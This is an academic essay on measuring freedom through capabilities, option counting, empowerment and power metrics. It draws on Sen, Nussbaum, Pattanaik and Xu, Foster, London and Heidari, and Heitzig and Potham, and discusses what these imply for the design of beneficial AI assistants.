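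Sen also distinguishes between the opportunity aspect of freedom, which is the range of things a person can achieve, and the process aspect, which is how the choice comes about. *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster, 2010) illustrates both with Jill, a new graduate who has just chosen to become a teacher. Her society might have already ruled out most other careers as unsuitable for women, including civil engineering, the one she preferred. A village chieftain might have pressed her to want what he wanted for her, or an official might have made the choice for her. Foster argues that even if Jill would have become a teacher anyway, learning any of this might change our evaluation of the outcome.

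Empowerment changes in some of these cases but not others. If Jill's society closes some careers to her, she can bring about fewer outcomes, so her empowerment falls, but it would fall just as much if the engineering firms had gone bankrupt. If the official chooses for her, nothing she does affects her career, so she has no empowerment over it. If the chieftain wears down her wish to be an engineer, every career is still open to her, so her empowerment stays the same. Effective empowerment would fall if his pressure made her choice more predictable, but it would also be lower if she had always wanted to teach.

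To illustrate the opportunity aspect of freedom, Foster imagines that Jill becomes a civil engineer, as she hoped. Foster compares a situation in which engineering was her only option with one in which she chose it from many desirable careers. Standard economic evaluation treats the two as equally good because it is based only on what she ended up with, while Sen thinks the second is better.

### Are options all that matters?

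His best-known argument for this concerns food. A fasting person and a starving person may be equally undernourished, but the fasting person could eat. If the food disappears, she can no longer fast, because she has nothing to give up. So losing an option she was never going to take is a real loss to her.

Sen suggests two ways to account for this. We can treat choosing as a valuable functioning in its own right, or we can "refine" each functioning by including the alternatives in its description. If $x$ is going without food and $S$ is a menu that includes eating, then fasting is $x/S$. When the menu shrinks to $T$, which contains only $x$, the person does $x/T$, which is a different functioning.

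This conflicts with a common axiom of rational choice, which holds that someone who picks $x$ from a large menu will still pick it from a smaller menu that contains it. Sen says he might read *The Times* when every newspaper is available, but if the government banned all the others, he might read one of those instead or, if he couldn't, perhaps no newspaper at all.

The fasting example supports the claim that freedom is valuable apart from what a person chooses, but it doesn't suggest that every unchosen option has value. A person who is fasting needs to be able to eat, but a second way of going hungry or a new brand of washing powder would add nothing to her fast.

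Other philosophers object that what people actually achieve (their functionings) should count as well as what they could achieve. Infants and people with advanced dementia cannot choose to be well nourished, so a helper who only offered them more options would be neglecting them. Capabilities can also depend on what other people do. Each parent of a small child may be able to take a demanding job only if the other does not, and we have to look at functionings to see who ended up with the career. Functionings are also easier to observe. Sen's life expectancy figures measure how long people live, not how free they are to live long, and he defends using them on the ground that nearly everyone who is offered a longer life takes it.

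Sen and Nussbaum prefer capabilities to functionings mainly to avoid paternalism. A government or assistant that aims at functionings may push people into a particular way of life, whereas aiming at capabilities leaves the choice with them. This is a good reason for an assistant to offer competent adults options, even if the options matter largely because of the lives people lead with them.

A more basic doubt in the forum discussion was whether people want control over the future for its own sake. A defender of empowerment had argued that drives for knowledge, status, curiosity and even fun can all be derived from a drive for empowerment. A critic replied that people and animals do things for fun long before they could know that this will give them more control. The critic argued that people want to have fun and not to suffer as ends in themselves, so an AI that aimed at empowerment would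 pursue different things for us than we want for ourselves.

The defender answered that evolution favoured creatures with more control, and that curiosity and fun are rough, efficient approximations of a drive for control. This may be true, but it only explains where the desires came from. Animals presumably enjoy eating because it keeps them alive, but someone enjoying a peach is not trying to stay alive. Later the defender conceded that an AI aiming at empowerment would always save the money that a person might spend on a nice meal, and proposed using empowerment for long-term goals and learned human values for the short term. This compromise is sensible, but it still requires the AI to learn what people value.

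The capability approach supports the critic here. Its functionings include being happy and being in good health, and it holds that money is useful only for what people can do with it. By the same reasoning, control over the future would matter for the lives it makes possible, apart from any value in choosing itself.

### A model of beneficial assistance

London and Heidari turn these ideas into criteria for AI systems, using two tests that empowerment lacks. One of them sets a floor. They rate each life in the capability set on a number of basic capabilities, for which they adopt Nussbaum's list, and set a minimum level for each one. A function $r$ gives the ratings, and $\theta$ is the list of minimums, which can vary with a person's characteristics because some disabilities put certain levels out of reach. The lives that meet every minimum make up what they call real freedom:

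$$Q^* = \{\, b \in Q : r(b) \succeq \theta \,\}$$

The symbol $\succeq$ means at least as good on every item. Chitra's new combination, in which she has the job, is home in time and is attacked on the road, is in $Q$ but not in $Q^*$, because it falls below the minimum for bodily integrity.

The other test uses the person's own considered values. A function $v$ scores each life on the things that matter to that person, such as career and family. London and Heidari keep these scores separate because they doubt that everything in a life can be measured on one scale. One life beats another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The set $M(Q, v)$ contains the lives that no other life in $Q$ beats, which they call the person's maximal life plans.

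If Ana cares about her career and her children, both (1,0) and (0,1) were in her set $M$ before she had the bicycle, because each is better than the other in one respect. Now $M$ contains only (1,1), which is better than both. She is better off, even though she has one best life instead of two.

London and Heidari say that an AI system may interact with someone only if two conditions hold. It must not empty $Q^*$, so at least one life above the floor has to remain. And for every life in $M$, the person must still have one that is at least as good by their own values:

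$$\forall b \in M(Q,v) \ \ \exists b' \in Q' : \ v(b') \succeq v(b)$$

Here $Q'$ is the capability set after the interaction. The system may remove options, even many, as long as it does not remove the ones that matter most to the person. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an interaction to be permissible.

London and Heidari also distinguish two grades of benefit. An AI confers a weak benefit if it improves $Q$ according to the person's everyday preferences. A smart speaker that plays music without the user needing to find a phone gives many users only a weak benefit. A meaningful benefit must improve $Q^*$ or $M$. Their examples include systems that find victims in collapsed buildings, and meal planners that help an older person with early cognitive decline keep living independently.

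London and Heidari's model protects options less than one might expect. Suppose Jill's values rank engineering above every other career in every respect. A society that removed every other career would then satisfy both of the model's conditions, provided that her life as an engineer is above the floor. Sen thinks that Jill has lost something in this case. London and Heidari could reply that a woman with only one possible career falls short on practical reason or control over her environment, which are both on Nussbaum's list. That reply works only if the description of her life includes the fact that she had no choice, as Sen's refined functionings would.

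London and Heidari write that giving a person a new way to carry out their life plan is a meaningful benefit. But their formula requires the new life to be better than at least one of the best lives the person could already lead. If an assistant gave Jill a third career that was neither better nor worse than the two she was torn between, this would not count as a benefit under the formula.

The model is most useful for describing how help goes wrong. London and Heidari define five kinds of failure. In each, someone, or a system acting for them, gets a person to lead a life that suits somebody else's judgement or purposes.

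- **Unjustified paternalism** replaces the person's judgement of what is good for them with another's. Adult children might install a monitoring system because they value their mother's safety, when she values her privacy more.
- **Coercion** uses force or threats to change what the person can do, as ransomware does when it locks someone's files until they pay.
- **Deception** shapes what the person believes about their options. The mother might accept the monitor because her children have hidden how much it records.
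- **Exploitation** gets the person to do what benefits someone else materially, without regard to whether it serves their plans.
- **Domination**, as London and Heidari use the word, is the general case, in which another party has enough power over a person's information or circumstances to get the choice it wants from them, whatever they value.

On their account, paternalism is sometimes justified. In a case they adapt from the philosopher Alan Goldman, two friends are talking on a subway platform. One means to go uptown, but she is absorbed in the conversation and steps onto the downtown train, so her friend pulls her off. This is acceptable because he knows what she would choose, she is missing a fact, there is no time to tell her, and a tug on the hand is less bad for her than taking the wrong train. He would have gone too far if he had stopped the whole train from leaving. Software that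 stops someone from sending messages while drunk can meet the same standard, especially if the user installed it while sober.

Empowerment would miss some of these failures. Deception may leave every option open, so the maximum in the formula does not change. An exploitative offer adds an option, so it may count as an improvement. London and Heidari account for exploitation by saying that unfair treatment pushes a person below the floor for affiliation, which includes being treated as the moral equal of others. This is plausible if the offer degrades her whether or not she accepts. But if she can refuse and live as before, all the lives she had above the floor are still open to her, and it is hard to see how the interaction has emptied $Q^*$.

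### Capability and empowerment side by side

Most of the pieces of Sen's framework have a counterpart in empowerment.

| | Empowerment | Sen | London and Heidari |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person chooses | actions | resources and how to use them | $x$ and $f$ |
| What turns choices into results | probabilities linking actions to later states | conversion factors | $c$ and $s$ |
| A result | a state of the world | a combination of functionings | $b$ |
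| Which results count | all that the person can reliably tell apart by acting | those the person has reason to value | those above the floor, and those best by the person's own values |
| What comes out | a number of bits | a ranking, sometimes with gaps | whether an interaction is permissible, and whether it is a meaningful benefit |

Empowerment handles conversion factors well because it measures what happens when people act, not what they own. Ben's bicycle therefore does not raise his empowerment. If each outcome is reliable, Ana goes from three reachable outcomes to four, which raises her empowerment from 1.58 bits to 2. A measure of wealth would have treated the two alike.

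The problem comes from treating states of the world as if they were functionings. Chitra can now reach a fourth state, in which she has the job, gets home in time and is attacked on the way. That state differs from the other three, so the bicycle gives her 2 bits, the same as Ana. A free bus ticket to a town where Ana has nothing to do would also have raised the number of outcomes she could reach to four. All three gifts provide 2 bits, but one lets a parent keep a job and look after her children, one exposes a woman to violence, and one is useless.

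A designer could fix this by leaving out the harmful states and merging the pointless ones, but would need some account of which states are harmful or pointless. Someone computing empowerment needs to know which actions a person can take, what each is likely to lead to, and how far ahead to look. Someone applying Sen's framework also needs to know what the person has reason to value, which may involve public discussion. London and Heidari's model requires a floor for each basic capability, the person's considered values, and information about the person's body, skills and society.

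The hardest part is knowing what a person values. London and Heidari warn that anyone who estimates another person's values is likely to be overconfident, and that such mistakes will be common. They offer their model as a shared vocabulary for people who work on AI and people who work on ethics, and don't intend a machine to use it to check its own compliance with their criteria. By contrast, researchers have already trained assistants on approximations of empowerment, in part because calculating empowerment doesn't involve the person's values.

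However, only part of the model depends on the individual's values. The floor uses $r$ and $\theta$, which are the same for everyone apart from the adjustment for personal characteristics. An assistant that knew how Chitra's neighbours behave, and that a life with regular beatings is below the floor, could work out that the bicycle gave her little, without knowing whether she wanted the job. It could therefore help her and still be goal-agnostic, although somebody would have to decide in advance which freedoms are basic.

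## Can freedom be measured by counting options?

London and Heidari's floor works only after somebody has decided which freedoms are basic, whereas counting a person's options requires no such decision. Since about 1990, economists have studied what we must accept if we measure freedom by counting. They ask which of two opportunity sets, or menus, gives more freedom to someone who will choose exactly one option.

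### Three axioms that force a count

In a 1990 paper, the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu set aside how well people do by choosing and tried to rank menus by freedom alone. They proposed three axioms, or conditions that a ranking has to meet. As Foster sets them out, they are:

1. Anonymity: all menus with a single option give the same freedom, whatever the option is.
2. Strict monotonicity: a menu of two options gives more freedom than either option alone.
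3. Independence: if we add the same new option to two menus, or take the same option away from both, their ranking does not change.

Pattanaik and Xu proved that the only consistent ranking that satisfies all three axioms ranks menus by how many options they contain. Yet each axiom seems harmless. For example, someone who can only have soup has no choice, and neither does someone who can only have curry, so it is hard to see why one would be freer than the other.

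The proof can be illustrated with two menus, one of soup and pizza and the other of curry and salad. By anonymity, soup alone ties with curry alone. By independence, adding pizza to both preserves the tie, so {soup, pizza} ties with {curry, pizza}. Pizza alone also ties with salad alone, and adding curry to both shows that {curry, pizza} ties with {curry, salad}. Both original menus tie with {curry, pizza}, so they tie with each other. Repeating these steps shows that any two menus of the same length tie.

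Longer menus then have to win. By monotonicity, {soup, pizza} beats {soup}. Add curry to both, and {soup, pizza, curry} beats {soup, curry}. Since {soup, curry} ties with every other menu of two, the menu of three beats all of them. The same reasoning works for any two lengths, so menu $A$ gives at least as much freedom as menu $B$ exactly when

$$|A| \ge |B|$$

where the bars stand for the number of options.

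Foster weakened the axioms to find out which one reduces freedom to a count of options. If a second option may leave freedom unchanged but never reduce it, the only additional ranking allowed is one on which all menus tie. If adding the same option to two menus may also turn a difference into a tie, we get rankings that count options up to some cap and ignore any beyond it. The cap loosely resembles the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that autonomy needs an adequate range of options, not the largest possible one. But all of these rankings depend only on the number of options, so Foster concludes that anonymity is the key axiom.

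Pattanaik and Xu did not think their result was a satisfactory account of freedom. They were suspicious of independence because it does not account for how similar the options are. Suppose one traveller can only go by train and another only in a blue car. By anonymity, they are equally free. If both can now also use a red car, independence requires that they remain equally free, though the first can choose between a train and a car and the second only between two colours of car.

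This example also counts against the weakened form of independence, which Foster regards as fundamental to the notion of freedom, because that form also implies that the traveller with two cars has at least as much freedom as the traveller with the train and a car.

### The same count in bits

When each action leads with certainty to a different outcome, $k$ options give $\log_2 k$ bits of empowerment, so empowerment ranks menus by their number of options, as in Pattanaik and Xu's theorem. It satisfies all three axioms because every menu with one option gives 0 bits, adding a second option always increases empowerment, and adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change their order.

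Taking the logarithm of the number of options only changes the units. A diner who chooses one of four dishes and one of two drinks has eight possible meals, which is 3 bits, with 2 for the dish and 1 for the drink. The bits from independent choices add up because the numbers of options multiply.

The theorem can therefore serve as a defence of empowerment in simple settings, because anyone who accepts the axioms has to rank menus the way empowerment does. But objections to counting options usually apply to empowerment too. The two measures differ when several actions have the same result, which empowerment counts once, and when results are unreliable.

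### Bad menus, cars and traffic lights

Sen objects to counting options because the count doesn't depend on how good they are. Foster discusses an example based on Sen's, in which one menu has a great, a terrific and a wonderful option, and another has a bad, an awful and a dismal one. If freedom is measured by counting, the two menus give equal freedom, and adding one more miserable option to the second would make it give more.

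The cars raise a separate problem, since both may be excellent. Empowerment does not solve it, because a red car in the drive and a blue car in the drive are different states of the world. Someone who can reliably bring about either has 1 bit of empowerment, the same as someone who can choose between a car and a train.

It is also unclear what counts as one option. Suppose one restaurant serves steak and fish, and another serves steak, fish and curry. The second offers more dishes, three against two. But the first will cook its steak in five ways, and the second in only one. If we count each way as a separate dish, the first offers six dishes and the second three. The ranking has reversed, although neither way of counting is mistaken and the diners' situation is the same under both.

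Empowerment deals with part of this problem, because it counts actions that lead to the same result as one. But somebody still has to decide which results are different. In the hallway with four doors, suppose each room has a lamp that the person can leave on or off. The person has 2 bits of empowerment if the model of the world records only the room, and 3 if it also records the lamp. A designer might reasonably leave out the lamps, but only because lamps seldom matter to people, which is a judgement about value. Heitzig and Potham list the choice of how finely to model the world among the things that could go wrong with their own approach.

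The philosopher Charles Taylor made a related objection in a 1979 essay on negative liberty. Albania's communist government had abolished religion, but its capital probably had far fewer traffic lights per head than London. Only some people practise a religion in public, most of them about once a week, whereas nearly everyone in a city stops at traffic lights every day. If we count the acts that each government prevents, Albania may therefore seem freer than Britain. Taylor thought this was absurd, and concluded that we cannot judge how free people are without judging which of their purposes are significant.

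### Can a measure of freedom leave value out?

In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), the philosopher Ian Carter defends a way to measure freedom without judging how important each option is. The freedom to worship is valuable partly because worship is valuable, which Carter calls its specific value. But if freedom is valuable as such, it also has non-specific value, which does not depend on what a person is free to do. If we weight each freedom by the importance of what it allows, "more freedom is better" means little more than that it is better to have more of what is important.

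We can say how much money two people have without asking who will spend it more wisely, and we would lose something if we could not. Carter wants to be able to say how much freedom people have in the same way. He proposes to measure the extent of the action open to them, describing actions physically, as movements through space and time. A physical description also limits the problem of the steaks, because the measure doesn't depend on how many names we give the same stretch of behaviour.

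Someone who accepts this approach can answer Taylor without appealing to significance. A red light rules out a few movements for half a minute. A government that abolishes religion has to close buildings, break up meetings, confiscate books and punish parents who teach it to their children, which rules out a great many combinations of actions over a lifetime. So Albania may have been less free even in purely physical terms.

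But this answer depends on the details. Suppose a government forbids only a single ten-second prayer. The ban removes very little physically, but believers would lose more than drivers do at traffic lights. Carter can reply that believers have lost a specific freedom of great value but not much freedom overall. I find this consistent, but it makes overall freedom a poor thing to maximise. An assistant that maximised it would accept the ban on the prayer in return for slightly shorter waits at the lights. Carter's argument supports using a value-free measure to describe how free people are, but it doesn't show that an assistant should aim only to raise that measure.

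### Bringing in preferences

Economists usually begin from what the person would choose. On the best-element ranking, also known as indirect utility, a menu is as good as its best option according to the person's own preferences. Foster shows that this ranking results when we replace anonymity with the condition that single options rank as the person ranks them, and add the condition that a menu at least as good as each of two others is also at least as good as the two combined. The second condition keeps the number of options from mattering.

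If we value a menu by its best option, a great option beats a dismal one, and a second car counts only if it is better than the first. But this measure misses the loss that Sen saw when a fasting woman can no longer get food. She was not going to eat, so her best option stays the same.

Walter Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu studied rules that combine the quality of the best option with the number of options. One rule compares the best options first and counts only to break ties, and another does the reverse. A more cautious rule ranks two menus only when quality and quantity agree. Foster reports that when there are five options and the person strictly ranks them, the cautious rule leaves about 10 per cent of comparisons between menus undecided. Under the rule that compares quality first, the fasting woman loses freedom. But the result would be the same if she had instead lost a second way of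 going hungry, which seems wrong.

Foster's own proposal allows for people not always knowing what they will want. He assumes that a person has several possible preferences and will find out which is theirs before choosing. One menu gives at least as much effective freedom as another if, under every possible preference, its best option is at least as good as the other menu's best. In his example, Kamala is a fan of Bollywood films who wants dancing and dislikes fights on some nights, and the reverse on others. We can score a film on a dance night by the number of dance scenes minus the number of fight scenes, and on a fight night by the number of fight scenes minus the number of dance scenes.

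Kenneth Arrow, the economist, added probabilities. His measure takes the best score that a menu offers under each preference and averages these scores by how likely each preference is. Here both kinds of night are equally likely:

| Menu | Best score, dance night | Best score, fight night | Arrow's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dance film | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| Balanced film | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fight film | −3 | 3 | 0 |
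| Dance and balanced | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Balanced and fight | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Dance and fight | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| All three | 5 | 3 | 4 |

On Foster's ranking, the dance and fight films together give more freedom than any single film, because Kamala can choose one to suit either mood. Adding the balanced film changes nothing, since she would never pick it. The ranking cannot compare the dance film alone with the fight film alone, because each is better on one kind of night. Arrow's average can compare any two menus, but it requires probabilities and a common scale for the scores.

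Arrow's measure also breaks independence. The dance film and the fight film tie at 0, but adding the balanced film to each gives one menu 2.5 and the other 1.5. Foster counts this against the measure. But a good measure probably ought to break independence if what an option adds depends on what is already there, as it did for the travellers, when a red car added more to the train than to the blue car.

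The value of an option also depends on when people learn what they want. Suppose Kamala has to book her ticket before she knows her mood. She might choose the balanced film to be safe, because its worst score is 0, compared with −3 and −5 for the other two. A menu with that film would then be better than one without it. For such cases, Sen proposes a stricter ranking, in which a menu counts as better only if it contains one option that is at least as good as everything on the other menu under every possible preference. An assistant that removes a compromise option may therefore harm someone who has to decide now, even if removing it would be harmless for someone who can wait until tonight.

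Other writers limit which preferences count. The economist Robert Sugden counts only those that a person might reasonably have had in the circumstances. It may be reasonable to prefer an apple to an orange, or the reverse, but nobody reasonably prefers a rotten apple to a good one, so the rotten apple adds no freedom. Pattanaik and Xu later worked on diversity, and some rules in this literature count an option only if it is not similar to one already on the menu. Under such a rule, a red car and a blue car count as one option, and a car and a train count as two.

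These repairs fit our judgements much better than a simple count, but they depend on knowing what is reasonable or similar. The colour of a car makes no difference to a commuter, but it may matter to somebody hiring one for a wedding. We judge similarity by the purposes options serve, so a measure of diversity needs some information about what people want.

### How ignorance brings the count back

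An assistant that knows nothing about a person's preferences might treat all possible preferences as equally likely. Foster points out that Arrow's measure then reduces to Pattanaik and Xu's count, if we score each option by the number of options it is at least as good as.

With three options in the world, the person's favourite scores 3, the next 2 and the last 1. If every order of preference is equally likely, a menu with one option has an expected score of 2, whichever option it is. A menu of two contains the favourite two times in three, and otherwise its best option is the second favourite, so its expected score is 8/3, or about 2.67. The full menu scores 3. In general, if there are $n$ options in the world and a menu has $k$ of them, the expected score of its best option is

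$$\frac{k(n+1)}{k+1}$$

which depends only on the length of the menu and always rises with it.

This may be the best argument for a goal-agnostic assistant that counts options, because it derives the count from the assistant's ignorance and doesn't need the axioms. It also explains why a count seems neutral. But it requires the assistant to be so ignorant that it thinks Chitra is as likely to want to be attacked on her way to work as to want to avoid it. No assistant trained on human writing is that ignorant. Once it knows that hardly anyone prefers dismal options to wonderful ones, it can no longer treat opposite preferences as equally likely, so two menus of the same length need not be equally good.

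Even under complete ignorance, the argument supports only the order in which a count ranks menus, not the size of the differences between them. If the world has 100 options, scored from 1 to 100, the expected score of the best option is 50.5 on a menu of one, 67.3 on a menu of two, 91.8 on a menu of ten and 96.2 on a menu of twenty. Empowerment rises by 1 bit with each doubling, but going from one option to two is worth almost four times as much to the person as going from ten to twenty. An assistant that measured progress in bits would therefore put too much effort into adding options to long menus. Like the other argument from ignorance, that options are an all-purpose means, this one values options only for what the person may end up with.

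### Counting goals instead of options

Heitzig and Potham count the goals a person could attain rather than the outcomes their actions could produce. A goal is a set of states of the world in which the person would have what they want. For example, the goal of getting home contains every state in which the person is at home.

They first define how capable a person is of attaining a single goal $g$ from the current state $s$:

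$$C^g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g \\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is a final state outside } g \\ \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\,[C^g(s')] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, and $\gamma$ is a number a little below 1 that makes later success count for less. The expectation depends on what the person would do if $g$ were their goal, and on what other people and the AI are likely to do. So $C$ is roughly the probability that the person would achieve $g$ if they wanted it, discounted for delay. Unlike empowerment, $C$ takes the person's mistakes into account.

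Heitzig and Potham then combine the capabilities for all possible goals into one number, using axioms much as Pattanaik and Xu did. Their neutrality axiom, which plays the same role as anonymity, requires that only the capabilities matter, not which goals they belong to. They also require that power rises with each capability, that a goal with the same capability in two situations does not affect how the situations compare, and that adding an unreachable goal changes nothing. These axioms imply that power depends on the sum over all goals of $f$ applied to each capability, where $f$ is some increasing function.

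Three more axioms determine the functions. One is a preference for reliability, on which being sure of one goal and unable to reach another is better than a coin toss for each. This means that $f$ must curve upwards. Another requires that if everything takes longer by the same factor, the ranking of situations stays the same, which leaves only powers of the form $C^\zeta$, with $\zeta$ greater than 1. The last concerns two parts of life that do not affect each other. The goals of the two parts combine by multiplication, but power should add, as with the dishes and the drinks, and this requires a logarithm. The result is the individual power metric:

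$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C^g(s)^{\zeta}$$

If a person can attain any of $k$ goals for certain, the metric gives $\log_2 k$ bits, which depends only on the number of goals. When success is uncertain, the metric also depends on the probability of success. With $\zeta = 2$, two certain goals give $\log_2(1 + 1) = 1$ bit, while four goals that each have a 50% chance of success give $\log_2(4 \times \tfrac14) = 0$ bits.

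The hallways show how this compares with the other measures. Suppose that the only goals are to end up in a particular room, and ignore the discount for delay:

| Hallway | Doors | Empowerment | Individual power, $\zeta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two doors, each to its own room | 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Four doors, each to its own room | 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Four doors, each to its own room, but each jams half the time and leaves the person in the hallway | 4 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
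| Four doors, all to the same room | 4 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Four doors, each to a random room | 4 | 0 bits | −2 bits |

Empowerment gives four doors that jam half the time the same score as two reliable doors, while the individual power metric favours the reliable ones. The bottom row shows Heitzig and Potham's main reason for choosing $\zeta = 2$. They think of a person who always gets the room they want as all-powerful, and of a person who gets a random room as powerless in the face of nature. It seems natural to place these two cases equally far from zero, at 2 and −2 bits, which requires $\zeta = 2$. This is an argument from symmetry, and someone who cared more about reliability could choose a larger $\zeta$.

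Negative scores arise only because the table leaves out the hallway itself. The coverage axiom requires every state of the world to belong to at least one possible goal. Some goal is therefore always already attained, so the sum never falls below 1 and power never falls below 0.

Counting goals helps with some objections to counting options. If nobody has goals that concern indicator lamps, a panel of switches that controls them adds nothing. But neutrality gives every goal on the list the same weight, so the result depends on the list. If the list contains "own a red car", "own a blue car" and "see my mother", two thirds of the weight is on cars. Coverage does not prevent this, since a single goal that contains every state would satisfy it.

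Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals may come in many more variations than others, and that someone could manipulate the list of goals. They expect that developers could derive the list from what language models have learned about human goals in general, which would bring in a good deal of information about what people value. In an appendix they consider making every state a goal, which avoids a separate list but makes the score depend on how finely the model divides up the world, as with the lamps in the four rooms.

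The same paper then combines individual scores into a measure for a whole population, with the most protection for people who have the least power.

### How long should the menu be?

The individual power metric determines where Heitzig and Potham's assistant would stop adding options. In their model, the assistant offers a person $k$ options, each of which fulfils a different goal. They assume that the person is Boltzmann-rational, which means that the person usually picks the option they want but sometimes picks another, and that a number $\beta$ measures how reliable they are. If the option they want has a value of 1 and all the others 0, the probability of picking the right one is

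$$C = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + k - 1}$$

which falls as the menu grows. All $k$ goals have this same capability, so the person's power is

$$I = \log_2 k + \zeta \log_2 e^{\beta} - \zeta \log_2 (e^{\beta} + k - 1)$$

The first term rises with $k$, and the last pulls the total down. The best menu is where one more option adds as much to the first term as it takes away through the last. That happens when $1/k = \zeta/(e^{\beta} + k - 1)$, and solving for $k$ gives

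$$k \approx \frac{e^{\beta} - 1}{\zeta - 1}$$

With $\zeta = 2$ and $\beta = 3$, the best menu has about 19 options:

| Options | Chance of picking the right one | Individual power | Bits from a simple count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 69% | 2.25 | 3.32 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 | 4.25 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 | 6.64 |
| 1,000 | 2% | −1.36 | 9.97 |

On a menu of a thousand options, which empowerment would favour, the person would almost never get what they wanted.

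But on the menu of 19, the person still picks the wrong option almost half the time. With $\zeta = 2$, the chance of success on the best menu is a little over one half whatever the value of $\beta$, unless the person is so unreliable that even a short menu is too long. Someone who failed that often would probably prefer a shorter menu. With $\zeta = 3$ and $\beta = 3$, the best menu has nine or ten options and the person succeeds about 70 per cent of the time. As $\zeta$ approaches 1, the best menu grows without limit. The choice of $\zeta$ therefore matters a great deal to the person using the menu, but the argument from symmetry was not about menus.

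The model also treats all wrong options as equally tempting and equally bad. People could handle more options than the formula predicts if a restaurant grouped its dishes or an assistant asked whether they eat meat. If a wrong option is dangerous, the menu should probably be shorter.

### What do people count?

In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) tested which of these rules people apply by surveying 4,902 people in Brazil, China, Colombia, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Portugal, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants read about Mr Green and Mr Yellow, two identical men who need a low-risk operation and four days in hospital to recover. Their insurance plans let them choose from different hospitals. Each hospital is rated out of 100 for its staff, excluding doctors, and separately for comfort. The choice of hospital does not affect the men's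 overall health.

Each participant compared 15 pairs of menus, each listing one to three hospitals. For every pair, they said which man had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best, and which man had the better plan, all things considered. The researchers then found which of 23 rules from the literature best fitted each participant's answers, allowing for some random errors.

When participants were asked about freedom, 68 per cent gave answers that fitted rules based mainly on the number of options, including 38 per cent whose answers fitted a simple count. Only 11 per cent fitted rules based on the best option, and 3 per cent fitted rules based on the preferences a person might reasonably have. When they were asked which plan was better, 37 per cent fitted rules based on the best option and 16 per cent fitted rules based on the number of options. The results were very similar across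 the ten countries.

Some of the comparisons test the philosophers' objections almost directly:

| Change to the menu | Gives more freedom | Makes a better plan |
|---|---|---|
| One good hospital (80, 80) instead of one mediocre one (60, 60) | 42% | 87% |
| A third hospital, almost the same as the other two | 73% | 52% |
| A third hospital, unlike the other two | 75% | 60% |
| A third hospital, far worse than the other two (20, 30) | 55% | 25% |
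| Three mediocre hospitals instead of one excellent one | 69% | 16% |

In the first comparison, 55 per cent of participants accepted anonymity and thought the men with one hospital each were equally free. But a large minority thought the man with the better hospital had more freedom. Near-duplicates mattered less than the car example suggests, perhaps because two hospitals with similar ratings are still different places, while a car's colour makes very little difference. Bad options mattered more, as 30 per cent thought the terrible hospital left freedom unchanged and 15 per cent thought it reduced freedom.

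The survey also bears on whether freedom is valuable apart from what people choose. Ferreira and colleagues looked at cases in which a participant thought one menu gave more freedom but the best hospital on the other was at least as good. If the participant still judged the freer menu to be the better plan, the researchers took this to show that they valued freedom for its own sake. Participants made this judgement in 48 per cent of these cases, and 85 per cent of those who faced such a case made it at least once. About a third made it at least once when they thought the best hospital on the smaller menu was better.

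This is good evidence that many people do not regard unused options as worthless, though it does not prove that they are right. Participants were judging other people's plans and had nothing at stake. They might also have thought Mr Green would enjoy having a choice, a possibility the researchers could not fully exclude. The order of the questions had some effect too, as 42 per cent fitted the simple count when the question about freedom came first and 34 per cent did when participants had to pick the best hospital first.

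Despite these limits, the answers raise a problem for an assistant that maximises the number of options. Most participants agreed that three mediocre hospitals gave more freedom than one excellent hospital, but then said that the man with the excellent hospital had the better plan. They did value an extra hospital on a short menu, but no menu had more than three, so the answers don't show whether anyone would value a nineteenth.

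## Do options correct for preferences shaped by deprivation?

Every way of improving on a simple count of options needs some information about what people want. An assistant could learn this from their behaviour, but what people want depends partly on which options they have had. Someone who could never go to college may have stopped wanting to, and an assistant that learns from her behaviour would conclude that college doesn't matter to her.

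### The fox and the grapes

In a fable told by Aesop and La Fontaine, a hungry fox cannot reach some grapes and says they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster uses the fable to ask why a just society should aim to satisfy people's wants if people adjust their wants to what they can get. Utilitarians judge an arrangement by how much welfare it produces. If welfare is the satisfaction of wants, keeping the fox from the grapes does not make him worse off, because he thinks they are sour.

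According to the preface to a later edition, Elster has two objections to judging arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. First, if wants adapted without limit, any arrangement would satisfy them, so the aim of satisfying wants would give no guidance about what to do. Second, the fox in the fable would have been better off with the grapes, however well he had adjusted to going without them.

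Elster describes preferences that adapt without the person noticing. As LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains, wanting what one cannot have is painful, and rejecting the want is a reaction to that pain.

Sen worried about people who have been poor for so long that they report being fairly content. A beggar with no hope of change, or a wife who has always lived under her husband's control, may take pleasure in small mercies and learn to want no more than seems possible. Sen cited a survey done near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health. Fewer than three in a hundred widows said so, although Sen had no reason to think the widows were healthier.

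Nussbaum's cases come largely from her work with women in India. One woman carried bricks in Kerala for decades, earning less than the men and with no chance of promotion as they had, and accepted this as the way things were. In a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, malnourished women without clean water showed no anger about their condition until a government programme encouraged them to discuss it. They then began to press local officials for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. An assistant that tracked satisfaction would have counted the programme as a harm, because the women became less content as their prospects improved.

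### The contented slave

Philosophers of negative liberty met the same problem when they tried to define freedom. Suppose that being free means that nothing prevents you from doing what you want. Let $W$ be the set of things a person wants to do, and $O$ the set of things open to her. On this definition, she is free when

$$W \subseteq O$$

which means that everything she wants to do is open to her. There are two ways to make this true: enlarge $O$ or shrink $W$. A slave who wants only what her master allows would therefore be perfectly free. Berlin compares the second way to treating a wounded leg by cutting it off, which also ends the pain.

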